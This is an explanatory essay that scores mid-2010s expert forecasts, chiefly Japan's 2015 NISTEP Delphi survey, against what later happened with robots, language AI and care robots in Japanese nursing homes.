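# Why mid-2010s forecasts expected too much of robots and too little of language AI

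## What the forecasts were and how they can be scored

Between about 2011 and 2018, governments, expert panels and consulting firms published forecasts of the years by which robots would help nurse old people, factories would run without workers on the floor, computers would hold a conversation and software would carry out research. Many of those years have now passed, and a common verdict is that the forecasters expected too much of robots and too little of language software. But some robot forecasts came true on time, and some language forecasts missed by only a few years. Checking the verdict takes some care, because the same date can be a minister's promise or an engineer's guess.

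### Foresight and the people who paid for it

Many of the forecasts came out of foresight, which is organised work, usually for a government, that describes possible futures to guide policy and research spending. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from Britain's Government Office for Science, distinguishes foresight from forecasting in the narrow sense by their assumptions. Forecasting models extend past trends on the assumption that the system behind them will keep working in the same way, while foresight allows for the system to change.

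In *Foresight in governments*, Dreyer and Stang (2013) looked at 22 governments and found that foresight was practised mostly in rich countries and had focused mainly on science and technology since the 1990s. Japan in the 1970s and South Korea in the 1990s used foresight to help them develop more advanced technology and decide where to spend public research money. Welfare states with tight budgets wanted cheaper and better-targeted policies. Armed forces buy equipment that lasts for decades, so they needed to anticipate the conditions in which it would be used.

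Japan has the longest record, with a national survey about every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), now part of the education and science ministry, has run the surveys since 1992. According to *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls 2016), the government at first wanted a shared view of priorities that would steer industry, and after the ministries were reorganised in 2001, the results fed more directly into the national plans for research spending. But an evaluation in 2014 and 2015 showed that few policymakers still knew the programme. Outside this system, consulting firms and trade bodies published their own figures, mostly about jobs and sales.

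### How a Delphi survey works

The standard way to ask experts when they expect something to happen is the Delphi survey, a questionnaire that many experts answer in two or more rounds, seeing the group's earlier answers before each new round. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, devised the method for military forecasting, according to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023). Other fields, especially medicine, have since adopted it.

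Suppose that in 2015 a committee writes a topic about a robot that moves a person from bed to wheelchair without a carer's help. Seven experts estimate when such a robot will be on sale, and their answers are 2018, 2019, 2020, 2022, 2025, 2030 and 2040. The organisers take the median, or middle answer, which is 2022. They also note the quartiles, the years that cut off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers, as a measure of how far the experts disagree. Then they send this summary back to the same seven people. The expert who said 2018 moves to 2020, and the one who said 2040 moves to 2030. The spread shrinks but the median stays at 2022, which the organisers publish as the forecast. Nobody sees who gave which answer, so a junior researcher can disagree with a famous one without consequences.

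*The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) compares the two rounds of the questionnaire behind Japan's 2015 survey. In the second round, the range of answers narrowed for about half of the topics, and the median forecast date moved later for about a fifth, typically by two or three years. NISTEP, which ran the survey, based its main analysis on the first round because it wanted the full breadth of opinion, so the dates in that analysis are a little more optimistic than those from the second round.

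A median also leaves out some of the experts' views. In that questionnaire, only the experts who expected a topic to come true gave a year. The calculation excluded those who answered "will not happen" or "don't know", so a date can look firm even when many experts doubt that the topic will ever come true. The median also doesn't show when a minority was more far-sighted than the rest. Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011) gives a clear example. The experts in Japan's sixth survey put the cloning of livestock from body cells at 2015, and just after they had answered, in February 1997, a Scottish laboratory announced Dolly the sheep.

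Some Delphi surveys produce no dates. In the version that the Government Office for Science teaches, 12 to 16 people name emerging issues and then rank them by importance, so the results cannot be scored as too early or too late.

### Four statements that all pass for predictions

An expert's expected date, such as 2022, is the year by which the expert believes a technology will probably exist. The further from that year the technology arrives, the more wrong the forecast is. The quartiles around the date excuse an error only a little, because they measure how much the experts disagree with one another, not how unsure each one is.

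A target is a result that a government or company commits itself to reach by a date. Whoever sets it may privately expect less, and may choose an ambitious date to free up funding or hurry suppliers. Missing the target is a failure to deliver, but it doesn't by itself show that they misjudged the technology. Some targets involved little forecasting. Dreyer and Stang, for example, describe China's five-year plans as largely economic and industrial wishlists.

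Market projections estimate the future sales of a class of products, often from an assumed need and an assumed rate of adoption. Suppose a million people in some country need lifting, and a consultant expects a tenth of them to get a robot that costs €5,000. The projected market is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × €5,000 = €500 million. If only a hundredth of them get one, sales are €50 million, even if the robot works exactly as its makers promised. The natural score is the ratio of actual to projected sales, which in this case is 0.1. A projection can also be right by luck, for example if the price is twice what was assumed and the adoption rate is half.

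A scenario is a story about one possible future, and its writers normally offer several at once (the British toolkit suggests four). They do not claim that any particular scenario will happen, so one that does not happen is not an error. They are wrong if real events fall outside all of the scenarios, for instance if every scenario for the office of 2030 assumed that software could not write a letter.

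Cuhls goes further and calls it nonsense to evaluate foresight as prediction at all, arguing that people do it to change the future. Japanese ministries used Delphi results in 1972 to signal to companies that they should bet on the fax machine, and a government that stops funding a technology after reading a survey makes the forecast false. This is a good argument against grading a whole foresight programme by its hit rate, but a weaker one against scoring a single forecast year. NISTEP asked thousands of experts when they expected each thing to exist, and their answers can be early or late whatever policymakers then did with them. The objection does show that we can't infer an error's cause from its size in years.

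### Forecast error

The score for a dated forecast is its forecast error, the year of arrival minus the forecast year. The error is positive if the development came late and negative if it came early. Cloned livestock was forecast for 2015 and arrived in 1997, so the error was 1997 − 2015 = −18 years.

"Arrival" can mean a working demonstration, a product on sale or wide use, so each forecast gets a separate score for each where its wording allows. A demonstration counts when a machine does the named task in front of outsiders or in a documented test. A product is on sale when customers other than trial partners can get it. Wide use means the technology has become ordinary among the people or firms the forecast was about, or has reached the forecast's percentage if it gave one.

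NISTEP's two dates fit these stages imperfectly. Technological realisation is the year in which experts expect someone in the world to achieve the technology, and a clear prospect in the laboratory is enough. Scoring that date against a working demonstration is slightly harsh on the experts, because a demonstration requires more. Social implementation is the year in which they expect the technology to be available or widespread in Japanese society, or internationally under Japan's lead. A product can go on sale decades before it is widely used, so the fair approach is to score this date against both stages.

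Suppose experts in 2015 predicted that the lifting robot would be demonstrated in 2020, on sale in 2022 and in wide use in 2024. Suppose also that a laboratory demonstrates a working robot in 2019, a company starts selling one in 2025, and hardly any care homes own one in December 2026.

| Stage | Forecast year | Year of arrival | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration | 2020 | 2019 | −1 |
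| Product on sale | 2022 | 2025 | +3 |
| Wide use | 2024 | not by December 2026 | at least +2 |

The last figure is a minimum, and it grows by a year every year until the robot is widely used. If the experts had predicted wide use in 2035, their forecast couldn't be scored yet.

Among forecasts for years after 2026, only those for things that arrived early have a score, so averaging the scored cases makes the forecasters look more cautious than they were. Overdue items bias the average in the same direction, because they are scored by their minimum delay, which understates how late they will turn out to be. Reporting arrived, overdue and pending cases separately is safer than combining them into one average.

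Small errors should count for little. Yokoo and Koshiba treat two calendar years as equal if they differ by no more than one, which is a sensible tolerance here too. Errors should also be judged against the length of the forecast, since being three years late is a modest miss on a seven-year forecast but a bad one on a one-year forecast.

### Traps in looking back

Loose wording is the most common problem in scoring these forecasts. In Japan's 1992 survey, experts expected artificial intelligence "that mimicks the thought process in the brain" by 2017. According to Yokoo, the panel that reviewed this forecast in 2009 judged it "partially realized", eight years before the forecast date. Almost any neural network fits the description, so almost any verdict on the forecast is defensible. The panels that assessed the old surveys used only three grades (fully, partially or not realised) and did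 not compare forecast years with actual ones, because the year of arrival is often hard to pin down. Anyone who does compare years should define what counts as arrival before looking up when it happened, and should give two scores where strict and generous readings produce different results.

A forecast can also name a particular technology when its function matters more. The 1992 experts expected a worldwide network of ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004. It never came, because another technology took its place. The forecast failed for ISDN, but it looks much better if scored as a prediction that nearly every country would have digital connections. Verdicts can also become outdated. The 1977 experts expected people to program computers by voice by 1996, and the 2009 panel marked this unrealised for lack of need. Software can now write code from a spoken request, which is roughly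 what the 1977 experts described.

Famous failures make a poor sample of past forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and found that several of the best-known failures are weaker examples than they seem. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". But on the same occasion he expected people to keep their economic advantage in rough physical surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face service. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Collections of forecasts have a similar weakness. About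 70% of the 65 forecasts of human-level AI in one widely used set came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. A complete questionnaire is better evidence than any such collection because it preserves the dull forecasts and the correct ones along with the embarrassing ones.

Missed targets are also different from failed forecasts, although both name a year. You can usually tell them apart from the document, because a target has someone who must deliver it and often a budget. You can still count how many years overdue a target is, but that number should not be averaged with experts' expected dates.

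### Robots and language software around 2015

More than a million industrial robots were at work in 2015. Most of them welded, painted or moved parts in car and electronics plants, repeating programmed movements behind safety fences. The successful home robot was the vacuum cleaner. In June, the Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank began selling households Pepper, a talking humanoid that could not do housework. The same month, the American defence research agency DARPA held the finals of its disaster-robot contest in California. The robots had to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs, while human operators guided them from a distance. Several fell over, and the winner took about 45 minutes to finish.

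By 2015, software had become much better at recognising images and speech. A neural network trained by deep learning, which uses networks with many layers and large sets of examples, had won a leading image-recognition contest in 2012. Given five guesses per picture, it missed the right label about 15% of the time, against 26% for the next-best entry, and by 2015 the best networks missed it less than 5% of the time. Phone assistants such as Apple's Siri could turn spoken words into text fairly well, but they handled the text much more crudely. Most worked much like scripted chatbots, which answer from prewritten rules or a fixed set of recognised requests. Translation services still relied largely on statistics about short phrases. Given the progress in image recognition, it was reasonable in 2015 to conclude that robots would be the first to benefit.

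The forecasters of 2015 had no large language model to look at. A large language model is a neural network that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole text is the product p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. At each training step, the network's penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. To write, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to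 the text and predicts again. Predicting text well draws on grammar, facts and the patterns of translations, arguments and computer code, so one model can do many language tasks that used to need separate programs. Further training on examples and human ratings turns it into an assistant that follows requests. Researchers at Google published the network design behind most of these models, the transformer, in 2017. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, eight years after the experts in Japan's survey answered their questionnaires.

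## Japan's 2015 expert survey: robots and language in one questionnaire

NISTEP's 10th Science and Technology Foresight, published in 2015, is the best single test of the common view that forecasters expected too much of robots and too little of language AI, because its experts predicted dates for both in the same questionnaire, using the same definitions. It records what thousands of Japanese researchers expected in the autumn of 2014 on 932 topics in eight fields, from computing and health to fisheries and space, including forecasts that nobody has quoted since.

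### Who answered the questionnaire

Committees of about ten specialists per field settled the topics in the summer of 2014, according to NISTEP's *全体結果*, the volume of overall results. Computing had 114 topics, and a new field for the service economy had 101, twelve of them under the heading of service robots. The first round ran online from 1 to 30 September 2014. NISTEP invited about 2,000 specialists from its own network and recruited others through learned societies and research institutes. The first round drew 4,309 respondents, of whom 1,933 answered again in October. About half worked at universities, and nearly four in five did research or development.

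Respondents chose their own topics, and half of them stayed within one of the 84 subfields. Computing topics drew an average of 84 answers but service topics only 38, so the dates for robot chefs and shop robots come from a fairly small group. Many respondents were also not specialists in the topics they answered on. Anyone who had read specialist literature on a topic, or had heard experts discuss it, could answer with "low" expertise. In NISTEP's *ICT・アナリティクス分野の調査結果*, the volume on computing, 54% of those who answered on machine conversation rated their expertise "low", as did 59% of those who answered on independent living for old people.

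NISTEP didn't say for which topics social implementation meant wide use and not just availability, so the only way to tell is from each topic's wording. In June 2024, NISTEP opened the twelfth survey in the series, which had 836 topics (NISTEP, 2024). By then, large language models were available for the experts to examine.

### Fourteen forecasts and their outcomes

The table scores six physical jobs and eight language or knowledge tasks. The forecast column gives the year of technological realisation followed by the year of social implementation, both from the topic list in NISTEP's English summary report. Forecast errors are in brackets. The table scores wide use only where the wording sets a threshold, such as most lessons or most maintenance work. Where a cell has two scores, the first reflects the more generous reading.

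| Topic | Forecast | Demonstrated | On sale or in service | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots or simulated humans serve customers in shops | 2021 / 2025 | not scored | not scored | not yet (at least +1) |
| Robot chef with over 20 dishes, doing over 80% of the cooking tasks | 2024 / 2027 | 2020 (−4), or not yet (at least +2) | not due | no threshold |
| Robots restock convenience stores | 2024 / 2025 | 2020 (−4) | 2022 (−3) | no threshold |
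| Robots do dangerous maintenance with human crews | 2023 / 2025 | 2022 (−1) | 2024 (−1) | not yet (at least +1) |
| Old and disabled people live without human help | 2025 / 2028 | not yet (at least +1) | not due | no threshold |
| Robot grows from infant level to adult work skills | 2030 / 2037 | not due | not due | no threshold |
| AI joins a conversation naturally | 2025 / 2030 | 2022 (−3), or 2025 (0) | 2022 (−8), or 2025 (−5) | no threshold |
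| Simultaneous interpreting in international trade | 2025 / 2030 | 2024 (−1) | 2025 (−5) | no threshold |
| Lifelike virtual receptionists | 2022 / 2025 | 2024 (+2) | 2024 (−1) | no threshold |
| AI teaches foreign languages at language schools | 2025 / 2026 | 2023 (−2) | 2023 (−3) | not yet (at least 0) |
| Written records from medical conversations | 2023 / 2025 | 2023 (0) | 2024 (−1) | no threshold |
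| Automatic fixing of minor bugs in large software | 2024 / 2025 | 2018 (−6) | 2024 (−1) | no threshold |
| Small programs built from a layperson's request | 2020 / 2025 | 2021 (+1) | 2022 (−3) | no threshold |
| Checking the validity of research papers | 2020 / 2025 | 2025 (+5) | 2025 (0) | no threshold |

The robot forecasters did best on shelf restocking. In 2020 the Tokyo company Telexistence tested a robot in convenience stores, with a person steering it remotely through a headset. Two years later FamilyMart, one of Japan's largest chains, began installing a newer model that refills the drinks cabinet mostly by itself and calls a remote operator when something goes wrong. It handles only bottles and cans, and staff still stock everything else. But the experts had predicted robots only for supplemental duties such as restocking, and these robots arrived about three years earlier than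 predicted.

The maintenance forecast is half right. In 2024 the railway company JR West started using a two-armed machine on a crane to work on structures above its tracks. An operator in the cab controls the arms. This fits the English wording of the topic well, but the Japanese version in NISTEP's computing volume defines implementation as robots carrying out more than half of the maintenance work, and they do far less than that.

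The shop topic covers both robots and software, because "electronically simulated humans" would satisfy it as well as physical robots would. Pepper was already greeting customers in SoftBank's shops in June 2014, three months before the questionnaire opened, so the forecast is about such service becoming common rather than being demonstrated. Some restaurant chains have come close. Skylark, which runs family restaurants all over Japan, had about 3,000 robots carrying plates to tables by the end of 2022. In ordinary shops, though, robots and screen characters do not usually serve customers. Self-service tills and ordering tablets took over part of the shop assistant's work instead, so the forecast was partly right if it was about replacing staff, but wrong about which machines would do it.

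Whether the robot chef has arrived depends on what counts as a cooking task. In 2020 a Chinese property group opened a restaurant complex in Guangdong where machines cooked from a menu of nearly 200 dishes, using ingredients that people had already washed and cut. If only the cooking itself counts, the robot chef could be said to have arrived four years early, but no robot has publicly done 80% of a kitchen's work when preparation and cleaning are included.

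The clearest miss among the robot forecasts is the system for independent living without human help. Existing machines can lift, fetch or watch for falls, but no system replaces the carer for someone who needs help with washing, dressing and eating. Because the topic is worded as a "support system", software such as reminders and voice control would count towards it, but the missing part is mostly physical.

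### The language tasks

On a generous reading, ChatGPT met the description in the conversation topic when it was released in November 2022, three years before the experts expected a demonstration and eight years before they expected a product. The Japanese wording is stricter and describes an AI that understands how the speakers relate to one another and can join in partway through. In November 2025, OpenAI added group chats to ChatGPT, starting with a trial in Japan and three other places. The model decides when to speak in these chats and when to stay quiet. By that stricter reading, the experts had the demonstration date exactly right and the product date five years too late.

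Interpreting followed a similar course. In November 2024 Microsoft presented an interpreter for its video-meeting service, Teams, that speaks the translation while the other person is still talking. Business customers could use it in 2025, along with rival products from Google and Apple. Companies still hire human interpreters when a mistranslation would be expensive, so a strict judge might require more than these products offer. Even then, the second date would be right only if meeting that standard took until 2030.

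Several of the more modest forecasts were almost exactly right. One was for software that assembles a small program for personal use. In NISTEP's Japanese wording, a layperson describes the program in ordinary language, with examples, and the system corrects the incomplete description through dialogue. The experts expected this in the laboratory by 2020. OpenAI showed its Codex model building a simple game from conversational instructions in 2021, and ChatGPT made the dialogue available to the public a year later. Software that turns a doctor's conversation with a patient into clinical notes went on general sale in the United States in 2023, the year the experts had given for its realisation. Japanese start-ups were selling similar tools by 2024.

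Even in software, years can pass between a demonstration and a product, as automated bug fixing shows. Facebook reported in 2018 that its internal tool SapFix was proposing fixes for crashes in its Android app, subject to engineers' approval. GitHub's Copilot Autofix, a comparable service for outside programmers, did not go on general sale until 2024.

Digital receptionists and the automated checking of papers were both realised later than the survey forecast. Companies had shown digital humans on screens before 2022, but these gave stock answers. Video characters that can hold an open conversation for a few minutes became available to businesses around 2024, though there is no agreed test of whether a visitor could easily tell one from a person. Well before the survey, publishers were comparing manuscripts with a database of earlier texts to catch plagiarism, but the survey topic also covers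 originality and authenticity, which would require a machine to read the argument. In 2025 AAAI, a large American AI conference, had a language model write an extra review of submitted papers alongside the human ones. That was five years after the forecast date for realisation, but it matched the forecast date for implementation.

On the generous readings, the eight errors at the demonstration stage range from −6 to +5, with a median of about zero. At the product stage they range from −8 to 0, with a median of −2. The experts judged the research fairly well on average but were too cautious about how soon people could use the results. In the subfield for vision and language, they expected an average of 5.0 years between laboratory results and use in society, compared with 3.6 for computing as a whole. For conversation, the actual gap was almost zero because the first convincing public demonstration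 was also the product.

The language app Duolingo began selling conversation practice with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in 2023, earlier than forecast. But the Japanese wording defines implementation as AI teachers giving more than half of the lessons at language schools, and human teachers still give most of them. None of the table's three thresholds for wide use, one in language and two in robotics, has been met. Forecasts that a machine would become available were much more accurate than forecasts that it would take over most of a job.

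The eight language and knowledge topics also make software look better than a random sample would. The computing experts expected a technique by 2025 for writing programs without remotely exploitable security holes, but programmers are still patching such holes. They also expected a portable device by 2025 that would let animals express their wishes in words.

### What a laboratory prospect does to the scores

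Technological realisation requires only a clear prospect in the laboratory, and taking that definition literally changes the robot scores considerably. In 2015 the British company Moley showed a pair of robot arms making crab soup by replaying a chef's recorded movements. A lenient judge could call that a clear prospect of a robot chef, nine years early. In 2025 researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo showed a humanoid rolling a man onto his side, as a nurse does to change a nappy or prevent bedsores. The same judge might accept that independent living was in sight on the forecast date. Even the robot that learns adult skills, forecast for 2030, could count as realised early, because by 2024 robots were learning to fold laundry from human demonstrations.

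On this reading, none of the six robot topics has an overdue date for realisation. This is a fair defence of the experts, since NISTEP gave them that definition. But a promising video is enough to meet it, which makes the forecasts very hard to get wrong. The definition also helps the language forecasts just as much. Microsoft demonstrated live speech translation on Skype in May 2014, before the questionnaire went out, so a lenient judge would have to score interpreting at −11. The experts clearly had something better in mind when they wrote 2025. A working demonstration is a more informative standard for both kinds of technology. By that standard, the robots that do one narrow job were on time or early, while the one meant to replace a carer is late.

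### Similar dates, unequal confidence

The survey's dates give little support to the view that experts expected robots soon and language software much later. The topics on natural conversation and independent living for old people both have a realisation date of 2025. The five speech and language topics in the computing field average 2024 for realisation and 2029 for implementation, compared with 2022 and 2026 for the twelve service-robot topics. Robots are two or three years ahead, but different people answered in the two fields, and some of the twelve topics, such as automated driving, are only loosely about robots. A two-year difference also means little because the dates have so little spread. Most answers fell on or near a few round years, and about 95% of the computing topics have a realisation date of 2025 or earlier, although the committee wrote them with 2050 in mind.

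The median leaves out the doubters, so their shares are more revealing. The table gives the percentage of respondents in the computing field who thought a topic would reach technological realisation or already had. It also gives their average ratings, from 1 to 4, of the topic's importance and the uncertainty of the research.

| Topic | Answers | Expected it | Importance | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
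| Robots for dangerous maintenance | 155 | 92% | 3.65 | 2.59 |
| Simultaneous interpreting | 109 | 89% | 3.53 | 2.81 |
| Independent living without human help | 174 | 89% | 3.71 | 2.81 |
| Lifelike virtual receptionists | 53 | 85% | 2.88 | 2.59 |
| AI language teachers | 144 | 78% | 2.90 | 2.66 |
| Natural conversation | 111 | 75% | 3.15 | 3.06 |
| Robot that learns adult skills | 158 | 56% | 3.08 | 3.26 |

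Here the common verdict has some support. Nearly nine in ten respondents expected a system that would let old and disabled people live without human help, while only three in four expected a machine that could join a conversation. They also thought the research on conversation was more uncertain. The published years don't show this difference because the two topics share a realisation date. However, respondents doubted the learning robot more than anything else in this table, and almost a quarter said it would never exist.

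In his commentary on vision and language in NISTEP's computing volume, Sadao Kurohashi described a field that had advanced steadily by collecting and analysing data. He saw in the survey answers a hope that systems with a large social impact were one step away. Respondents expected language software to keep improving, but on the whole they did not expect it to break with existing products and markets. They rated the vision and language subfield second lowest of twelve for this kind of discontinuity.

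Toyoaki Nishida, writing on artificial intelligence, explained that his subfield had left out the question of whether machines would surpass human experts in favor of topics with a direct effect on daily life and the economy. This was sensible for a survey meant to guide research policy, but as a result none of the nine AI topics concerned a single program that could do many kinds of language work. Respondents dated the language teacher, the interpreter and the bug fixer as separate inventions. All eight language and knowledge products in the first table came on the market between 2022 and 2025, and most of them rely wholly or partly on large language models.

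### Robots as 40% of the economy

The boldest robot forecast in the survey is almost impossible to score. In the English list, people reach a social consensus about machines and, as a result, "the contribution of robots to the economy will reach 40%", with realisation in 2025 and implementation in 2030. The longer version also includes a new set of three laws of robotics, accompanying legislation and a stable society in which people and machines work together. Each date therefore covers several events that could happen decades apart. It is also unclear what it would mean to realise a social consensus in a laboratory five years before society reaches it.

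The percentage is also hard to pin down. If "contribution" means the output of the robot industry, it is less than 0.2%, since Japanese manufacturers produce roughly a trillion yen's worth of industrial robots in a good year, in an economy of about 600 trillion yen. A more generous measure would count everything that robots help to make, including most cars, but human workers in the same plants also contribute to those cars. The Japanese text says "machines", with "robots" in brackets after it. If that covers all equipment, software and buildings, the forecast was already true before the survey began, because their owners received between a third and a half of national income, depending on how statisticians treat depreciation and the self-employed.

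None of the parts that can be checked had happened by December 2026. Japan's 2025 law on artificial intelligence promotes research and use but contains no new laws of robotics. The consensus had therefore missed its first date, and its second had not yet passed. The 40% should not be scored, or quoted as proof that Japanese experts expected too much of robots.

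## Care robots in Japan

The experts in NISTEP's survey expected that by 2025 a system would let old people live without human help. Japan's ministries had already issued statements about care robots that gave dates and, in some cases, sums of money. Since 2016, nursing homes have reported which devices they own, so these statements are easier to check than most.

### What the ministries forecast and promised

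In 2009 a panel at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) forecast that robots providing day care and nursing would be in Japanese households within five years, The Japan Times reported. Officials also expected Japan's robot market to reach about 6.2 trillion yen in 2025, including about 4.2 trillion linked to care.

The household forecast doesn't specify a device, so whether it came true depends on what counts as nursing. Under a loose definition, it had already come true before the panel met, because Paro, a furry robot seal that responds to touch and sound, had been on sale in Japan since 2005. If nursing means helping someone out of bed, onto the toilet or into the bath, robots still don't do it in ordinary homes, and the forecast is at least 12 years overdue.

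Another, much smaller METI projection put sales of care robots at 16.7 billion yen in 2015 and 404.3 billion in 2035, which implies growth of about 17% a year. The 2035 figure is less than a tenth of what officials in 2009 expected for 2025, although the two figures may not cover the same products.

In February 2015, the Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, a cabinet body, set targets in its *New Robot Strategy* (2015). The best known is a domestic market of 50 billion yen for care robots by 2020. The English text has "surgical robots" instead, which is almost certainly a translation error, because its footnote derives the sum from demand at nursing sites and the executive summary from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat gives the same amount for nursing care robots. Officials estimated the potential market from growing demand, better technology and falling prices, and then adopted the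 estimate as a sales goal.

The strategy also aimed to use robots to move people, cutting carers' risk of back pain to zero by 2020, though the summary mentions only reducing a high risk. Another target was to raise from 59.8% to 80% the share of people willing to use robots when caring for someone. A more modest goal was to have monitoring devices for residents with dementia on the market from 2015. The government met that goal, since about 15% of nursing homes had monitoring devices two years later.

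### Sales

Sales fell far short of the target. Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, cites the book's figure of about $19 million for sales in Japan in 2018, out of $48 million worldwide. Japanese sales were therefore roughly 2.1 billion yen, only an eighth of what METI had projected for 2015, and would have had to grow 24-fold in two years to reach the target. The national government alone had spent more than $300 million on developing and promoting the machines.

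A transfer aid, which helps move someone from bed to wheelchair, cost about 570,000 yen on average, according to the health ministry's summary of *令和6年度介護報酬改定の効果検証及び調査研究に係る調査* (2026), its survey of care providers in autumn 2025. At that price, the target of 50 billion yen a year equals about 88,000 machines annually, or nearly six for each of Japan's roughly 15,000 nursing homes.

The 4.2 trillion yen projected for 2025 could not be reached under any definition. The average monitoring device costs about 250,000 yen, so reaching that figure would require selling about 17 million of them in one year, more than twice the number of people in Japan certified as needing care.

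### What the homes bought, and whether a bed sensor is a robot

Two surveys show which devices spread. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from 857 nursing homes to a 2017 survey by the Care Work Foundation, a Japanese public-interest body. The health ministry's 2025 survey covers a wider range of residential and short-stay services, so the two adoption columns below show the general direction but not exact growth rates. The last column gives the share of all adopters, including day centres and home-visit services, that told the ministry they no longer use the device.

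| Device | Adopted, 2017 | Adopted, 2025 | No longer in use, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (bed and room sensors) | 14.9% | 47.2% | 1.8% |
| Bathing aids | 2.9% | 26.2% | 2.7% |
| Transfer aids | 7.7% | 15.8% | 18.7% |
| Mobility aids | about 1% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| Communication robots | 2.8% | 2.9% | 18.8% |
| Toilet aids | 0.5% | 2.2% | 12.8% |

Monitoring devices, which alert staff when a resident has left the bed or fallen, are the clear success. Their adoption rose from 30.0% in the 2022 financial year to 47.2% in 2025, so nearly half of these services now have a robot if monitoring devices count as robots. Excluding monitoring and bathing devices, the most common device is the transfer aid, which about one service in six has. Nearly a fifth of the services that bought a transfer aid have stopped using it, so the share still using one is closer to one in eight.

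The jump in bathing aids probably reflects, in part, a change in what people report. In 2017 about four in five nursing homes had a special bathtub, which the Care Work Foundation listed separately from robots. The bathing aids in the 2025 survey cost an average of 3.3 million yen each, which suggests that many of them are mechanical baths.

METI's usual definition requires a robot to sense, decide and act physically. A sensor that sends an alert to a carer's phone fails the third condition. But the government's 2015 strategy argued that this definition was becoming outdated, and it listed monitoring among the fields that developers should work on. The sensors therefore counted as care robots under the strategy from the start, rather than being added later to improve the government's results, and they arrived on time.

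Adoption looks almost complete when the category is widened further to all care technology, which includes record-keeping software and staff radios. In the 2025 national survey, 90.5% of special nursing homes, which look after people with severe needs for the rest of their lives, had at least one such item. The wider category also gave a higher figure in Fukuoka Prefecture's late-2025 survey of 1,386 care services, where 27.5% had care robots at least in part, but 73.8% had either robots or information technology. About one in six of the services approached in Fukuoka replied, and about one in three in the national survey, so both surveys may overstate adoption if keen users were more likely to answer.

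Sensors also improve the sales result, but not enough to meet the 2020 target. Japan has about 43,000 residential care services, excluding short-stay services, which often share a building with a nursing home. If the share with monitoring devices rises by nearly six percentage points a year, about 2,500 services buy them for the first time each year. If each buys 20 devices at the average price, they spend about 12.6 billion yen a year. This figure is a guess and leaves out replacements, but it is six times the 2018 market and only a quarter of the 2020 target.

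### Why lifting a person is hard to automate

Care homes often give up transfer aids, even though they are meant to take over the work that hurts carers' backs. The anthropologist James Wright watched staff try three machines during fieldwork in a nursing home: Hug (a wheeled lifter), Paro and SoftBank's Pepper. According to Marshall, residents there who needed lifting had to be lifted eight times a day, and 86% of the staff complained of back pain. Even so, Wright reports that the staff stopped using Hug within days.

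A woman who weighs 50 kg and cannot stand alone needs help to get from her bed to a wheelchair. A carer tells her what is about to happen, rolls her onto her side, sits her up, waits for any dizziness to pass, then takes her weight and turns her towards the chair. A machine would have to solve several problems at once to do the same.

The first difficulty in lifting a frail 50-kilogram woman from bed is force. The machine has to support about 490 newtons through thin skin and brittle bones. Two narrow arms would press too hard in a few places. A sling or padded support spreads the load, but somebody has to roll her over to put a sling underneath. Her weight also shifts as she leans back or grabs the bed rail, and the machine must yield to these movements without dropping her. An industrial robot avoids these problems because it grips identical, rigid parts in known positions.

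Residents also have different physical limitations. One has stiff knees, another cannot move her left side, and a third is recovering from a broken hip. Hug suits people who can lean forward onto it and hold on, and Wright found that it could lift only a few of the residents comfortably.

Then the woman has to agree to let the machine lift her. Someone with dementia may have forgotten the machine since the morning and be frightened of it, so a carer has to explain it and reassure her each time. Since the carer is already at the bedside, she could do the lift herself.

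A robot that lifts people must be heavy or have long legs, or it will tip forward. Its weight multiplied by the distance from its centre of mass to its front wheels must be at least the person's weight multiplied by how far she hangs in front of those wheels. If she hangs 40 cm in front and the machine's centre of mass is 20 cm behind, a 50 kg woman needs a machine of at least 100 kg. Robear, a bear-faced research robot that could lift a person in its arms, weighed 140 kg when the Japanese institute Riken showed it in February 2015, and it never went on sale. Longer legs reduce the weight needed, but they have to fit under the bed, and the machine needs storage space between lifts.

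The staff in Wright's study objected that wheeling the lifting robot Hug from room to room cut into their time with residents. If 20 residents each needed eight lifts a day and the robot added three minutes to each lift, the extra time would come to eight hours, a full working day for one carer.

Finally, the machine has to save enough money to justify its price. Care workers earned 965 yen an hour on average in 2017, so a transfer aid at 570,000 yen costs as much as about 590 hours of their work. A device that makes each lift slower never recovers that cost through saved wages. It protects workers' backs, but this saves the home money only if fewer workers resign or fall ill. Among providers with no care technology, 68% told the ministry that the purchase cost was a reason they had none.

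Homes that keep the machines seem to benefit. Of the providers that had bought transfer aids, 84% said the aids had eased the physical or mental strain on staff. In a January 2020 survey of more than 700 managers by Eggleston and colleagues, about 86% agreed that wearable transfer robots reduce physical burdens such as pain. These are managers' opinions, not injury counts, so they can't show how far the risk of injury fell. Transfer robots cannot have reduced it to zero by 2020, because most homes did not own them.

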